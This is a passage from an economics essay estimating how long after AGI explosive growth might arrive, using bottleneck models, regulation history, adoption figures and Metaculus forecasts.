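AI could remove many mental bottlenecks, but physical construction would still take time. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and once reached about 15%, so explosive growth would need only twice the fastest pace on record. They also find that investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly. But China was copying factories that already existed elsewhere, and its new workers could travel to them by train. An AI boom would need enormous numbers of new kinds of robots, made in factories that nobody has built yet.

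Energy and land would not run out soon. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and buildings cover under 2% of habitable land. Getting permission to use either could take longer than building.

Regulation could lengthen the lag a great deal without stopping growth forever. Laws might require a human doctor or judge even for tasks that AI can do. One study in Cunningham's collection estimates that existing rules could cut Europe's gains from current AI by over 30%, if those rules halve AI's reach in the work they cover. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would last, because the rewards for abandoning them would be so large. They compare AI to the textile machines that Britain banned from export. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and skilled workers anyway, and the government repealed the bans in the 1840s. But the bans lasted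 for decades, and a delay that long would explain the whole implied lag.

Some gains may never appear in output figures. If a free AI tutor replaces a $50 lesson, the pupil is better off, but measured output falls by $50 unless the family spends the money on something else. Estimates suggest that counting the value of free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. Uncounted gains would have to be hundreds of times larger for output figures to miss 30% annual growth.

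### What adoption so far can show

American firms are adopting AI fairly quickly. The share using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, half of firms would use AI by about 2031, close to the crowd's AGI date. If booms do begin when half of businesses have adopted a technology, much of the usual 20-year wait could be over before AGI arrives. However, using a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a company around AI.

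Profits have not kept up with adoption. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). A bottleneck in the other work needed for a release could explain the gap between coding and releases. If coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release and nothing else speeds up, coding 2.8 times as fast would yield 30% more releases, and even instant coding would yield only 56% more. The download figures suggest a further limit, since users have only so much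 time for new apps.

This evidence helps us judge how fast firms reorganise, and it counts against a very short lag for AI that still needs people to work with it. It can't show how output would respond once AI could do the remaining work too. In the bottleneck table, automating the first tenth of tasks adds 11% to 23% to output, which would be easy to miss over a decade. Cutting the human share of tasks from 20% to 10% doubles or quadruples output. We would therefore expect weak effects today whether or not AI will eventually do the last tasks.

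Davidson drew a similar conclusion from seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus ran on US data up to 2014. Five gave no sign of an approaching growth explosion, and the other two pointed to one around 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 but barely changed it for 2050 to 2100.

### Why jobs and growth can move separately

An employer who replaces a $60,000 worker with a $54,000 AI system saves $6,000 a year. The country produces no more of what the worker made, and it gains only if the worker finds something else to do. AI that is slightly cheaper than people could therefore destroy many jobs while adding almost nothing to growth.

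Growth could also rise sharply without high unemployment. In a model by Korinek and Suh, which Cunningham summarises, full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year and cuts wages by about 85%, but everyone keeps working. That could change if people decided the wages were too low to be worth working for. But *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of such models, finds that wages could rise or fall, because output grows enormously while workers' share of it shrinks sharply.

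Under the bottleneck formula, reconciling the Metaculus forecasts of 7.41% growth and a third fewer American jobs five years after AGI would take a strong bottleneck. Suppose AI takes over that third of the work and nobody who loses a job finds another. Output then ends up 23% above its ordinary path, as the growth forecast requires, if σ is about 0.34. The estimates of σ between capital and labor that Erdil and Besiroglu cite are higher, from 0.45 to 0.87, which means a weaker bottleneck. With σ at 0.5, growth would average 11.6% a year, the crowd's upper quartile. If every displaced worker moved to the remaining tasks, employment wouldn't fall, and output would end up 84% above its path even with σ at 0.34.

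High unemployment after AGI would therefore be weak evidence that explosive growth was near, because it could mean that displaced workers weren't moving into the tasks that limited output.

### Three years, two decades or never

The same bottleneck model can give almost any lag, depending on how fast AI takes over tasks. In one hypothetical case, AI already does half of today's human tasks on the AGI date, σ is one half, and displaced workers always move to the remaining tasks.

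| Share of today's tasks that AI takes over each year | First year of 30% growth after AGI |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 3rd |
| 4 points | 6th |
| 2 points | 18th |
| 1 point | 43rd |
| 2 points, until people do only 20% of tasks | never (growth peaks at 21%) |

A three-year lag is reasonable for someone who expects AI to be in use across the economy before it meets the last AGI criterion, enough chips and robots to be ready, and new equipment to produce far more per dollar than today's. The share of tasks AI already does on the AGI date matters as much as how fast that share grows. If AI did only a tenth of tasks on that date and took on another four percentage points each year, growth would reach 30% in the 16th year instead of the 6th.

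Steady automation at two percentage points a year, which would be fast by historical standards, could produce a lag of two decades even without a disaster or a ban. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where AI learns from the data that production generates. In that model, automation can be rapid at first but takes a long time to reach nearly every task. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and full automation, and part of that time would fall before the AGI date.

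It is reasonable to expect that growth will never reach 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, if people keep about a fifth of tasks, whether by law, by preference or because machines can't do them, or if production keeps needing three dollars of equipment for each dollar of annual output. Neither assumption is extreme, which makes the crowd's 27% chance of no explosive growth look low. But an economy can change completely without ever reaching the threshold. Korinek and Suh's 18% growth would double output about every four years. The 4% growth that economists and AI experts forecast under rapid AI progress would be a much smaller change, consistent with AI taking over only about half a percent of all tasks each year.

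If a system has only just met Metaculus's criteria for AGI, a lag of two decades before an economic boom, or no boom at all, is easier to defend than a lag of three years. The median stated lag of three to four years may still be sensible, because futures with a boom are disproportionately ones where AI spreads quickly.
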